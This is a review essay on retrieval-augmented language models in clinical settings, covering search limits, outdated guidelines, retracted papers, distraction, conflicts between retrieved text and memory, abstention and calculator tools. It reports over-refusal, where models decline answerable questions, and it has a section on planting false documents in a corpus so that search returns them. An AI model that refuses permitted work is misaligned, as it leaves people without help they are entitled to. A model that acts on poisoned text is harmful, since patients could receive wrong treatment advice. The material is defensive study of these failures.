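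In patient records, clinicians abbreviate heavily and routinely note what a patient does not have. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) argues that finding the right notes in a patient's record will limit clinical AI tools more than invented statements will. Clinical software has long used rules for the simpler cases. One program, NegEx, looks for phrases that signal negation and filters out the conditions they apply to, which considerably reduces false matches. Such rules work less well when the wording is unusual.

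The NevIR benchmark measures how well search models handle negation. It uses pairs of documents that are almost identical except for a negation, with one question for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random ranking would score 25%. Most of the models in the original study scored about that or lower. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models and found clear progress. Language models that read the question together with a list of candidate documents and rank them did best, though still worse than people. Training on NevIR's examples raised scores on NevIR. But of the types they trained, only a cross-encoder, which reads the question and one document together, carried the improvement over to questions that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips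 grow in the Netherlands?" The others may have learned the style of the examples more than how negation changes meaning.

### What a single embedding cannot represent

Better training might reduce these errors, but the length of the embeddings would still restrict which combinations of documents a search can return, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*.

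Suppose a corpus has n documents and users might need any k of them together. For every such set, there must be a question vector that scores each document in the set above each document outside it. Weller and colleagues require a gap of at least 2γ between the two groups, so that small errors do not upset the order. With embeddings of d numbers, this is possible only if

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

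where the left side counts the possible sets. The proof compares two different sets, S and T. Some document i belongs only to S, and some document j only to T. The question vector for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the one for T must do the reverse. Since all the vectors have length 1, the two question vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore never overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small balls fit.

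With a gap of 0.2 and ten million documents, each embedding must have at least 61 numbers for the search to be able to return any set of 10 documents, 521 for any set of 100, and 4,257 for any set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 numbers. A medical system that gives the model five or ten passages is therefore well within the proved limit.

Weller and colleagues also let a computer place the vectors freely, using the correct answers to guide it. Returning every pair from 100 documents still took more than 18 numbers per vector, although the proved minimum is 4. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that embeddings of 1,024 numbers can represent every pair from about 4 million documents. Kim and colleagues' PubMed corpus is much larger, with 23.9 million articles. However, doctors will never need every possible pair, and the theorem does not identify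 which combinations will fail.

Working encoders fail well before they reach the mathematical limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", each with two correct profiles. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the correct profiles in the first 100 results. With only 46 profiles, the best encoder placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in the first two positions. Embedding length cannot fully explain these failures, because freely placed vectors solved the 46-profile version with just 12 numbers each. Training an encoder on similar questions barely helped.

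An ordinary keyword search scored almost perfectly on the full set because the word "apples" appears in the right profiles. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the encoders. Medical searches need to handle both exact terms and synonyms. A rare drug name calls for an exact match, but a patient who asks about a "water pill" needs a passage about diuretics.

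### Combining searches and reranking

Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. The keyword half usually relies on BM25, a formula that rewards shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Its scores are on a different scale from cosine similarities, so Venkatesh and colleagues merged the two lists by position, a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

$$s(d) = \sum_{r} \frac{1}{60 + r(d)}$$

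r(d) is the position of passage d in each list. In the pregnancy example, suppose the adult-dose passage ranks 1st in the embedding search and 40th in the keyword search, while the warning ranks 8th and 2nd. The adult-dose passage scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026, and the warning scores 1/68 + 1/62, or about 0.031. The warning now ranks higher because both searches placed it near the top.

The next step is reranking with a cross-encoder, which can compare the word "pregnant" in the question with every word of the passage. An encoder turns the passage into numbers before anyone has asked a question, so those numbers cannot be tailored to the details that matter for that question. Running a cross-encoder on a million passages would take far too long, so Venkatesh and colleagues reranked only the best 100 from the merged list.

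| | Embeddings only | With keyword search | With reranking too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the first ten results | 69.3% | 73.2% | 79.9% |
| Share of the first five results that were relevant | 29.9% | 31.4% | 36.1% |
| Word overlap with the expert answer (ROUGE-1) | 0.382 | 0.385 | 0.407 |
| Median search time | 0.04 s | 0.35 s | 0.91 s |

The cross-encoder may not explain all of the improvement, because the reranking stage also dropped passages that scored as irrelevant and avoided near-duplicates. The stage also gave the model longer passages, up to 1,500 characters instead of 700, which could have improved the answers by itself. However, when Venkatesh and colleagues cut the passages to 900 characters, the overlap score was still 0.404, so most of the improvement probably came from better selection. The extra search time hardly matters when the whole process takes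 15 seconds or more.

These gains are useful and took little effort, but a fifth of the relevant documents were still missing from the first ten results. Word overlap is also a weak measure of medical quality, since an answer can match most of an expert's words but give the wrong dose.

### When the evidence is spread over many studies

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. Whether weight-loss drugs help people with high blood pressure depends on a group of trials, and a search that returns only three of them may give a lopsided picture. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 20 new Cochrane reviews to measure how much of the evidence chatbots find. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, all with web search, were asked to answer each review's question and list the individual studies. On average, an answer cited 39.2%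 of the studies included in the Cochrane review. ChatGPT cited 63.1%, Claude 37.0% and Gemini 17.3%.

The chatbots favoured large trials. The odds that a chatbot would cite a study rose by 50% with each doubling in its number of participants, after adjustment for the study's age, citations and free availability. This preference is partly useful because larger trials usually give more precise results. But a small trial may be the only one to include children or patients with kidney disease, and a doctor treating such a patient would need to know about it.

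Repeating the search helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues asked each question 36 times, varying the chatbot and the user's stated role (patient, clinician or researcher). Together, the answers cited 74.2% of the included studies, nearly twice the average for a single answer. Much of this gain came from using different chatbots. ChatGPT's 12 answers to each question together cited 68.6% of the studies, not much more than its average answer did.

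Another remedy is to stop similar passages from crowding out the rest. After reranking, Venkatesh and colleagues chose passages one at a time and lowered the score of any candidate that resembled those already chosen. This prevents one long article from supplying every passage, but it cannot add a study that the first search missed.

### Superseded and foreign guidelines

A search can return an outdated guideline when the corpus contains both the old and new editions, even though retrieval is meant to protect against outdated knowledge. The editions usually share a title and most of their text, so their embeddings will be close together. The older one may rank higher if its wording is closer to the question.

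Bergamaschi and colleagues tested how much this matters with 630 cases in which the advice in BMJ Best Practice had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Without any documents, seven Gemini models followed the new advice in 70.9% of cases on average. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, less than a third of the 15.0 points gained by giving the models the new edition. When given the old edition, every model scored well below its score without documents.

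Guidance also differs between countries. On 731 pairs of cases that differed only in whether US or international advice applied, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. Web search added 4.2 points to scores on the international versions, and the guidance edition for the correct region added 18.9. The edition for the wrong region sharply lowered scores on both the US and international versions. Legal research has a similar problem with jurisdictions and overruled cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the seven models tested, graded all the models' answers. It gave the same grade as physicians in 89% of 200 cases, but the researchers had tuned its instructions on those same cases. Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the old and new editions because the gap is so large.

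A simple date cut-off is a crude remedy, because a guideline from 2012 may still be in force, while a web page from last month may repeat outdated advice. The system needs a record of which document replaced which. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) show that much of this record can be built automatically. They used a language model to link guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic, and produced 3,411 chains of successive versions.

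Guan and colleagues then wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where the advice had changed, and tested whether agents that choose their own searches would find the current version. The agents made little difference:

| Questions about | GPT-4.1 alone | with ToolUniverse | with Biomni | GPT-5 alone | with ToolUniverse | with Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current guideline | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
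| Older guideline | 27.4% | 30.9% | 29.6% | 37.7% | 51.9% | 43.6% |

ToolUniverse and Biomni are collections of research tools that include literature search. The only clear gain on current guidelines is GPT-5's 5.6 points with ToolUniverse, since changes of one to three points on 721 questions could easily be chance. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the agent found the right guideline in a database of medical papers. It also ran a general web search, which returned conflicting documents, and its final answer was wrong. A filter that admitted only official guidelines might have prevented this.

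The second row is a reason to label old guidelines instead of deleting them. Someone reviewing a treatment from 2018 needs the advice that applied in 2018, and the models' recall was far worse for older guidelines than for current ones. Searching improved GPT-5's score most on questions about older guidelines, by 14 points.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for fraud or serious error, but the text usually stays online and may remain in the corpus being searched. A retracted paper can still match a question perfectly because its text may not mention the retraction.

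In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, gave nine free AI tools the keywords of 15 retracted papers and asked for an overview of each topic and its relevant articles. Microsoft Copilot presented the retracted paper without a warning for 2 of the 15 topics, ChatGPT and Gemini for 3 each, and Claude and Perplexity for 6 each. The three tools designed for research did no better. ScienceOS and Consensus presented it without a warning for 6 topics each, and SciSpace for 8. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some of these tools rely on databases that are not regularly updated with retraction notices. Ten of the papers were the most cited retracted papers, so the rates may differ for more obscure ones.

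A tool that rarely relies on retracted papers may be failing to find them rather than recognising that they were retracted. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots with 93 questions, each drawn from a retracted paper on stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question came from, so without a check for retractions, better search apparently led to more answers based on retracted papers.

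Language models cannot reliably check from memory whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without internet access on 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, the output wrongly stated that the paper had not been retracted. The opposite error was rare, with 28 false reports of retraction when the models were given only the titles and abstracts of 34,070 sound papers.

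A simple program would do better by checking references against sources that record retractions, such as PubMed and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that tools do this automatically. The check should run whenever the system answers a question, because a journal may retract a paper years after it entered the corpus. It would still miss bad papers that no journal has retracted.

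### Weak evidence and curated corpora

Far more papers are weak than retracted. An embedding mainly reflects what a study is about, so a careful trial and a badly designed one on the same drug can rank side by side. In Liu and colleagues' test, Cochrane's reviewers had considered and excluded from their review an average of 11.4% of the studies in an answer. Some of these may still be sound and relevant, since reviewers also exclude studies that cover the wrong patients or treatment. But a reader of the chatbot's list would not learn that experts had excluded them, or why.

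People who search the open web for health advice are probably at greater risk of getting the wrong evidence. Liu and colleagues told the chatbots to use only original research. Most patients would not think to do so, and could get an answer based on a clinic's advertising or a forum. Even with that instruction, the chatbots cited 36.1% of the studies Cochrane included when users introduced themselves as patients and 42.8% when they said they were researchers, although the requests were otherwise almost identical.

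Specialists deal with weak evidence by grading each study on its design, size and agreement with other studies. A search system could store these grades and use them to help rank results, but it would have to balance quality against relevance. A strong trial in healthy adults may be less useful for a pregnant patient than a weak study of pregnant women.

The editors of a curated corpus such as BMJ Best Practice weigh the evidence before they write a recommendation, so the search does not have to. On the main set of 3,200 cases, web search raised the Gemini models' scores by only 0.8 points on average, and searching the BMJ articles raised them further. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance in 83.1% of cases from memory and in 96.2% when Bergamaschi and colleagues gave it the right excerpt. The comparison favours the curated corpus, because the cases and the marking criteria came from it.

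Curation also has drawbacks. *Position* (2026), a critique of how medical AI treats patient outcomes, warns that guidelines simplify and usually offer no alternative for patients who do not take their treatment as prescribed. In the studies that Amugongo and colleagues reviewed, 78.9% of the datasets were in English and the rest in Chinese, so a hospital that works in another language may have to build its own corpus. A small corpus can also leave the system with nothing useful to retrieve. The system should then either decline to answer, or search more widely and warn the user.

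### Planted documents

Someone may publish a false document on the open web, or in any corpus that outsiders can add to, in the hope that a search will return it. A supplement seller, for instance, has a motive to do this. The document needs to look relevant to the search and plausible to the model, and it can do both without being true.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) measured how false copies affect a search, though it did not stage an attack. The researchers had a language model rewrite documents from five collections to deny facts in the originals, then added the rewritten versions to the collections. They checked what share of the separate facts, including the new denials, appeared in the first 20 results. That share fell by 5 to 27 percentage points, and it fell in every collection for keyword search and both embedding models. Some of the drop was unavoidable because there were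 more statements to cover in the same 20 results. But it means that a reader of those results would often see a claim without its contradiction, and might see only the false version.

A false document that reaches the model may do similar harm to the superseded guidelines, which lowered the score of every Gemini model. Reranking offers little protection, because a false passage can answer the question directly. The more promising defences control what enters the corpus. A hospital can let only its own editors add documents, record each document's origin, and limit web searches to a list of trusted sites. For advice that would change a treatment, the system could also require support from a second source that does not simply repeat the first. This would sometimes hold back correct advice, particularly new advice that only one organisation has published.

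## What does the model do with the evidence it is given?

After the search, the model has to combine the retrieved passages with the knowledge stored in its parameters. The passages may contain everything an answer needs, only part of it, or nothing relevant. They may also contradict the answer the model would have given from memory, in which case either could be wrong. A model that handles one of these situations well may handle another badly.

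### Passages that suffice and passages that fall short

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test than relevance. Passages are sufficient for a question if they contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Likewise, a passage on a drug's adult dose is relevant to a question about a child's dose but not sufficient to answer it.

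Retrieved text can be sufficient to answer a question even if the answer it gives is wrong. For example, a superseded guideline that states a dose is sufficient for a question about that dose. The test for sufficiency is practical because a program can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples.

Joren and colleagues sorted the questions in three general-knowledge tests by whether the passages supplied were sufficient to answer them. The passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a test that requires combining facts from several passages. Large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with sufficient passages, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so even a perfect search would leave some errors.

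The large models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. Sometimes a model could answer without the passages, and sometimes the passages supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest. A passage might say only that a drug is a diuretic, for example, and the model could supply the effect of diuretics on potassium. Such answers help the reader, but no retrieved source supports the whole conclusion.

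### Irrelevant text

Irrelevant passages can do harm because models often fail to ignore them. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, added an irrelevant sentence to each of a set of US medical licensing exam questions, using a medical term from a wrong option. In one question, a boy with a urinary infection had joked that a novel's plot was as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o treated the joke as a hint and chose the wrong answer, a virus with single-stranded DNA.

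Such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. Commercial models lost just under 4% on average, and general open models almost 11%. The test with extracts from Harrison's textbook, which lowered most models' accuracy, comes from the same study. Models that lost more accuracy with the jokes tended to lose more with the textbook too, but the link was weak (r² = 0.17), so distraction probably explains only part of the textbook's effect.

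Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) built a harder version in *EXCISE*. They had a language model write several distracting sentences for each wrong option and kept the one that most misled a reference model. The accuracy of nine open models fell by 19 to 32 percentage points. In one case the added sentence was about an aunt's parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. The model wrote in its reasoning that the parrot was a red herring, then used it as a clue and chose "teardrop cells". Instructions to ignore irrelevant information changed the accuracy of three models by half a point or less.

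Hong and colleagues also altered the models' internal calculations so that nothing after the added sentence could draw on it. Average accuracy in four models rose from 40.8% to 64.4%, close to the level without the distraction. The models still contained the knowledge needed to answer correctly but failed to ignore the sentence. A method that automatically finds the suspect sentence recovered 16.7 to 22.8 points of accuracy, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by about 2 points. It needs access to the model's inner workings, so a hospital that rents a commercial model could not use it.

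These sentences were designed to be worst cases, and ordinary irrelevant text does less damage. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on 11 tests by 7.6%, and random chat history lowered it by 19.3%.

A model can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring what it retrieves. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical agent whose training rewarded only correct final answers. When the researchers replaced everything it retrieved with material for other questions, its accuracy fell by only 5.18 points. Such an agent is hard to distract, but it would probably also be slow to adopt a new guideline. Because it searches before every answer, users could easily think it relies on the evidence it finds.

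### When the text contradicts the model's memory

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) created such conflicts on purpose in *ClashEval*. They collected nearly 1,300 questions on six subjects, including 249 on drug doses from UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. Six models answered each question from memory and then with a document. Some documents gave the correct answer, and others gave one that the researchers had altered, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor between 0.1 and 10.

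| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o followed wrong documents nearly twice as often as Claude Opus, but the two models used correct documents almost equally. A model can therefore resist false text without ignoring text in general.

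The models accepted small errors in a document more often than large ones. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams from memory, while the reference gave 30. It still answered 20 when given a document that listed 300 milligrams, but answered 45 when the document listed 45. This is a concern in medicine because a pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold overdose, while a dose 50% too high is easier to miss. The models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

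When Wu, Wu and Zou added four similar documents, GPT-4o followed the wrong one 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% in the matching run with a single document. But the extra documents also reduced accuracy on drug doses when one of the documents was correct, from 86.3% to 81.9% for GPT-4o and from 82.7% to 71.9% for Claude Opus.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of wrong evidence in *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*. Their systems retrieved solved examples similar to the task at hand, some of which the researchers had deliberately mislabeled. The table shows F1 scores (100 is perfect) for three of their tasks, each with the best-performing open model.

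| Task | No retrieval | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 80% wrong | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a biomedical conclusion follows from a text | 63.2 | 91.2 | 87.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Classifying patients' social circumstances | 74.7 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Extracting drug effects and doses | 26.8 | 45.7 | 45.1 | 30.1 | 40.0 |

Retrieval still helped on all three tasks when a fifth of the labels were wrong. When all of them were wrong, the score for social circumstances fell to zero, presumably because the model copied the labels, but drug extraction still scored better than without retrieval. Li and colleagues suggest that even a mislabelled example shows the model the form an answer should take.

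They also tested what they call self-awareness by asking the models whether a retrieved example was a bad one. Every example had a wrong label, yet the models recognized fewer than 12% of them as bad on six of eight datasets, and none on two of those. Developers therefore can't count on a model to report bad evidence. However, mislabelled examples differ from false medical claims, and all five models tested were open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

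### Newer models and false medical claims

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added one invented sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy over 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the originally correct answers became wrong. GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting lost 36.1% of its correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high setting, the most accurate model without the false sentence, lost 65.0%. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly more resistant to the false sentence but made both Gemini models less resistant.

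How often a claim overturned a right answer depended heavily on the claim's apparent source. Claims presented as a guideline or hospital document did so in 69.5% of cases, plain statements in 65.2%, and claims presented as the patient's own belief in 18.5%. Invented exceptions and thresholds were especially effective. This is a problem for retrieval because guidelines are written in an authoritative tone and consist largely of thresholds and exceptions.

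Clinicians and other reviewers examined 89 of the answers given after a false claim. They judged that 34 were wrong, had accepted the claim and could cause serious harm, and that another 41 were wrong with low or moderate potential for harm. Wrong answers were more common in this sample than in the whole test, so it is a better guide to the severity of such errors than to their frequency.

The test is harsher than normal use because the false sentence was part of the question, not one passage among others, and most claims in a hospital's guidelines are true. In a sample of test items, reviewers agreed only 84.3% of the time that the original answer was still correct after the added claim. The results show that models from early 2026 still abandon correct medical answers when a short false text contradicts them, but the questions differ from those in ClashEval, so the results cannot show whether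 models have improved since 2024.

Competing evidence helped more than warnings did. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a sentence for every option, including a true one for the right answer, average accuracy was 70.5%, about the same as with no added text. However, 18.7% of the right answers still became wrong, and improvements in other answers offset these losses in the average. On the hardest set of questions, a search tool cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses from 81.5% to 16.1%, although the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7%. A warning that the added text might be false reduced losses by only 10 to 14 percentage points.

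A second source does not by itself ensure a correct answer, though. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six open models a correct biomedical document together with one that contradicted it. Reversing the order of the documents changed both the models' answers and their confidence.

### Why no fixed rule works

Suppose a model learned one dose in training and a retrieved guideline gives another. The model should use the retrieved dose if the guideline changed after training, but the learned dose if the search returned a superseded edition or a page with a misprint. Always following the text or always relying on training would fail in one of these cases, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which case applies. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that scores for the same Gemini models rose with the current BMJ guidance and fell with the old edition.

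A more flexible rule is to keep whichever answer the model is more confident in. Wu, Wu and Zou tried this by comparing GPT-4o's confidence with and without the document, after adjusting for its tendency to be more confident when it has one. In a test with equal numbers of wrong documents and wrong memories, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of cases, but errors from keeping a wrong memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. These figures imply that the rule raises accuracy only if the document is wrong in more than about a quarter of conflicts. In a well-kept corpus the document would probably be wrong less often than that, so the rule would lower accuracy.

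Models can accept the evidence they are given even when it conflicts with obvious facts. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about treatments and reports of the trials that answer them, and replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer "uncertain". They chose that answer more often without the trial reports than with them, and with the reports they rarely chose it, even when the treatment was mustard gas. One response explained a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material. When the models were told to be sceptical, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was still less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

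The models were asked what the studies showed, so a model that reported a benefit from mustard gas was in a sense doing what it was asked. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually be faithful to the text they receive. But they object that no evidence seems implausible or dangerous enough to make the models stop and question it, as a doctor would.

Information about the sources, such as who issued a document, when, and whether something has replaced it, could settle a conflict. Dates can help even when a model answers from what it learned in training, which may include both an old fact and its replacement. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models gave an outdated answer although they could also produce the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt led the models to give the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. The questions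 were about who held a given position, so the effect on medical facts is uncertain.

### Retrieved text can discourage abstention

Adding retrieved passages makes models less likely to decline to answer, even when the passages do not contain the answer. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is the intended effect of retrieval, since many of the passages did contain the answer. But in many cases where the passages were insufficient, all the models gave wrong answers instead of declining. Joren and colleagues suggest that being given any text may make a model more confident.

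Questions with no answer isolate the effect better. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Across nine models, access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the average rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, so search had a modest effect on most models' abstention.

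Models abstained least often when a question left out essential information, doing so 27.7% of the time without search and 22.0% with it. In a clinic, an example would be a request for a dose that doesn't mention the patient's kidney function. The better reply is to ask about kidney function, but a search will nearly always find some dose to report.

Xie and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that people mostly write down what is known. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, compared with 16% to 20% when all of them appeared to offer an answer. Telling the models that they could decline to answer raised their average abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

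Such instructions are less useful when the text is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and told small models to abstain if the evidence was misleading. The instructions failed, unsurprisingly, since a model that does not already know the right answer has little basis for spotting the wrong one. The altered passage still counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

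Models can also be too cautious. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined to answer even though their passages contained the answer. A large version of Qwen3 did so 12.0% of the time, and a Claude model did so most often. Declining whenever the passages were insufficient would have discarded many right answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and let the builder choose how cautious the system should be. This raised the share of right answers among the questions the models answered by up to 2% to 10%.

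### When retrieval pays

A short calculation shows how good a search has to be before it helps. Let a be the model's accuracy without retrieval, s its accuracy with sufficient passages, i its accuracy with insufficient ones, and c the share of questions for which the search finds sufficient passages. With retrieval, overall accuracy is cs + (1 − c)i. This is higher than a when

$$c(s-a) > (1-c)(a-i), \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{a-i}{s-i}$$

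provided that a lies between i and s. The left side of the first inequality is the gain from good searches, and the right side is the loss from bad ones.

Suppose s is 0.95 and i is 0.70. A model that scores 0.80 from memory gains once c exceeds 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. A model that scores 0.90 gains only once c exceeds 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, because a good search raises its score less and a bad one lowers it more. This may help explain why similar systems have produced different results. Kim and colleagues' search covered 33% of the facts that answers needed, while Vollmer and colleagues' search found 92% of the relevant guideline sections. If those figures were shares of questions, and so could be used as c, the weaker model would lose about 2 points with the first search and gain 13 with the second.

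The calculation treats passages as either sufficient or not, ignores abstention and counts every error equally, so a fatal dose weighs no more than a wrong date. It also assumes that sufficient passages are as likely to be true in one corpus as in another. The most important simplification is that it gives both models the same s and i, although a stronger model may be harder to distract. If the stronger model scored 0.85 with insufficient passages instead of 0.70, it would break even at 0.50.

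The formula also shows how much a good filter helps. A program could check the passages, discard those it considers insufficient and let the model answer from memory instead. On Joren and colleagues' examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged roughly 7% of sufficient passages and 7% of insufficient ones. With those error rates, and if the model's memory is equally accurate whether or not the passages are sufficient, the break-even point falls from 0.40 to about 0.05 for the weaker model and from 0.80 to about 0.23 for the stronger one. Medical passages may be harder to judge. GPT-4o recognised only a third of the relevant ones in Kim and colleagues' tests, so a hospital would have to measure its filter's error rate on its own questions.

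## Do calculators, code and databases improve clinical reasoning?

Retrieval can give a model the right formula, but the model still has to find the patient's values and work out the answer. Tools can do the arithmetic and fetch a laboratory result exactly as the hospital stored it. In most of the trials above, tools improved clinical calculations more than retrieval did, though mainly with older models. Even with tools, the model still has to read the case and choose the calculation.

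### The tool loop

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MedCalc-Bench*, asked GPT-4 for the LDL cholesterol of a 37-year-old man with swollen feet. His notes gave a total cholesterol of 215 milligrams per decilitre, an HDL cholesterol of 10 and triglycerides of 385. A common formula subtracts the HDL and a fifth of the triglycerides from the total:

$$\text{LDL} = 215 - 10 - \frac{385}{5} = 128$$

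GPT-4 wrote out this formula with the right numbers and then gave the answer as 142. With a cholesterol calculator available, the same request would go through six steps:

| Step | Who or what does it | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Put descriptions of the available tools into the model's input | Software | Yes |
| Decide whether to use a tool, and which one | Model | No |
| Find the arguments in the notes (215, 10 and 385) | Model | No |
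| Check the format of the request and run the calculator | Software | Yes |
| Add the result, 128, to the model's input | Software | Yes |
| Call another tool, or answer and explain the result | Model | No |

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop formally. In each round, the model chooses an action based on the task so far and the latest result. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

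A deterministic step gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong every time. *AgentMD* describes a system that used language models to write more than 2,000 calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6% of their tests. A correctly written calculator can also be unsuitable for a particular patient. The cholesterol formula becomes unreliable when triglycerides exceed 400, but a simple program would still return a number.

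Developers can narrow the model's choices. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works in a simulated hospital record system. Its developers limited blood test requests to a menu of 246 codes and blocked the model from generating anything else, so it can't request a test that doesn't exist, though it can still request the wrong one. In another safeguard, described in *MeNTi* (2025), the model can call a unit converter while filling in a calculator's inputs instead of converting the units itself.

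### Errors of formula, data and arithmetic

The cholesterol question is one of 1,047 in MedCalc-Bench, which covers 55 calculators popular with clinicians. Thirty-six use equations, and 19 add up points for features such as age or a symptom. Most equation answers count as correct if they fall within 5% of the reference, while point scores have to match exactly. GPT-4 did best of the eight models tested, none of which had tools. It scored 20.8% when it answered directly, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when it also saw a worked example for the same calculator.

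Khandekar and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by the first mistake in each. The table shows GPT-4's mistakes as a share of all its answers:

| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | Wrong formula or rules | Wrong data from the notes | Wrong arithmetic | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 35% | 19% | 8% | 62% |
| Worked example | 20% | 13% | 16% | 49% |

Seeing an example did not make GPT-4 worse at arithmetic. Each wrong answer was classified only by its first mistake, so an arithmetic error that a wrong formula would have hidden was counted once GPT-4 had the right formula. GPT-4 also classified the mistakes, and it was right in 89% of the 200 cases that the researchers checked by hand.

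A calculator with the formula built in removes the errors in the first and third columns if the model picks the right calculator, but it doesn't remove the extraction errors in the second. Even when GPT-4 was given a worked example, such a calculator would have left at least 13% of its answers wrong, and more if any formula errors had hidden extraction errors.

Extraction errors matter more as the number of inputs grows. If a model reads each value correctly with probability e, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all n values right is

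$$P(\text{all inputs correct}) = e^{\,n}$$

The risk scores in MedCalc-Bench need 11.5 inputs on average. With 12 inputs, a model that reads 99% of values correctly would get them all right 89% of the time, and one that reads 95% correctly would do so only 54% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster in badly written notes, which would make these figures somewhat too low.

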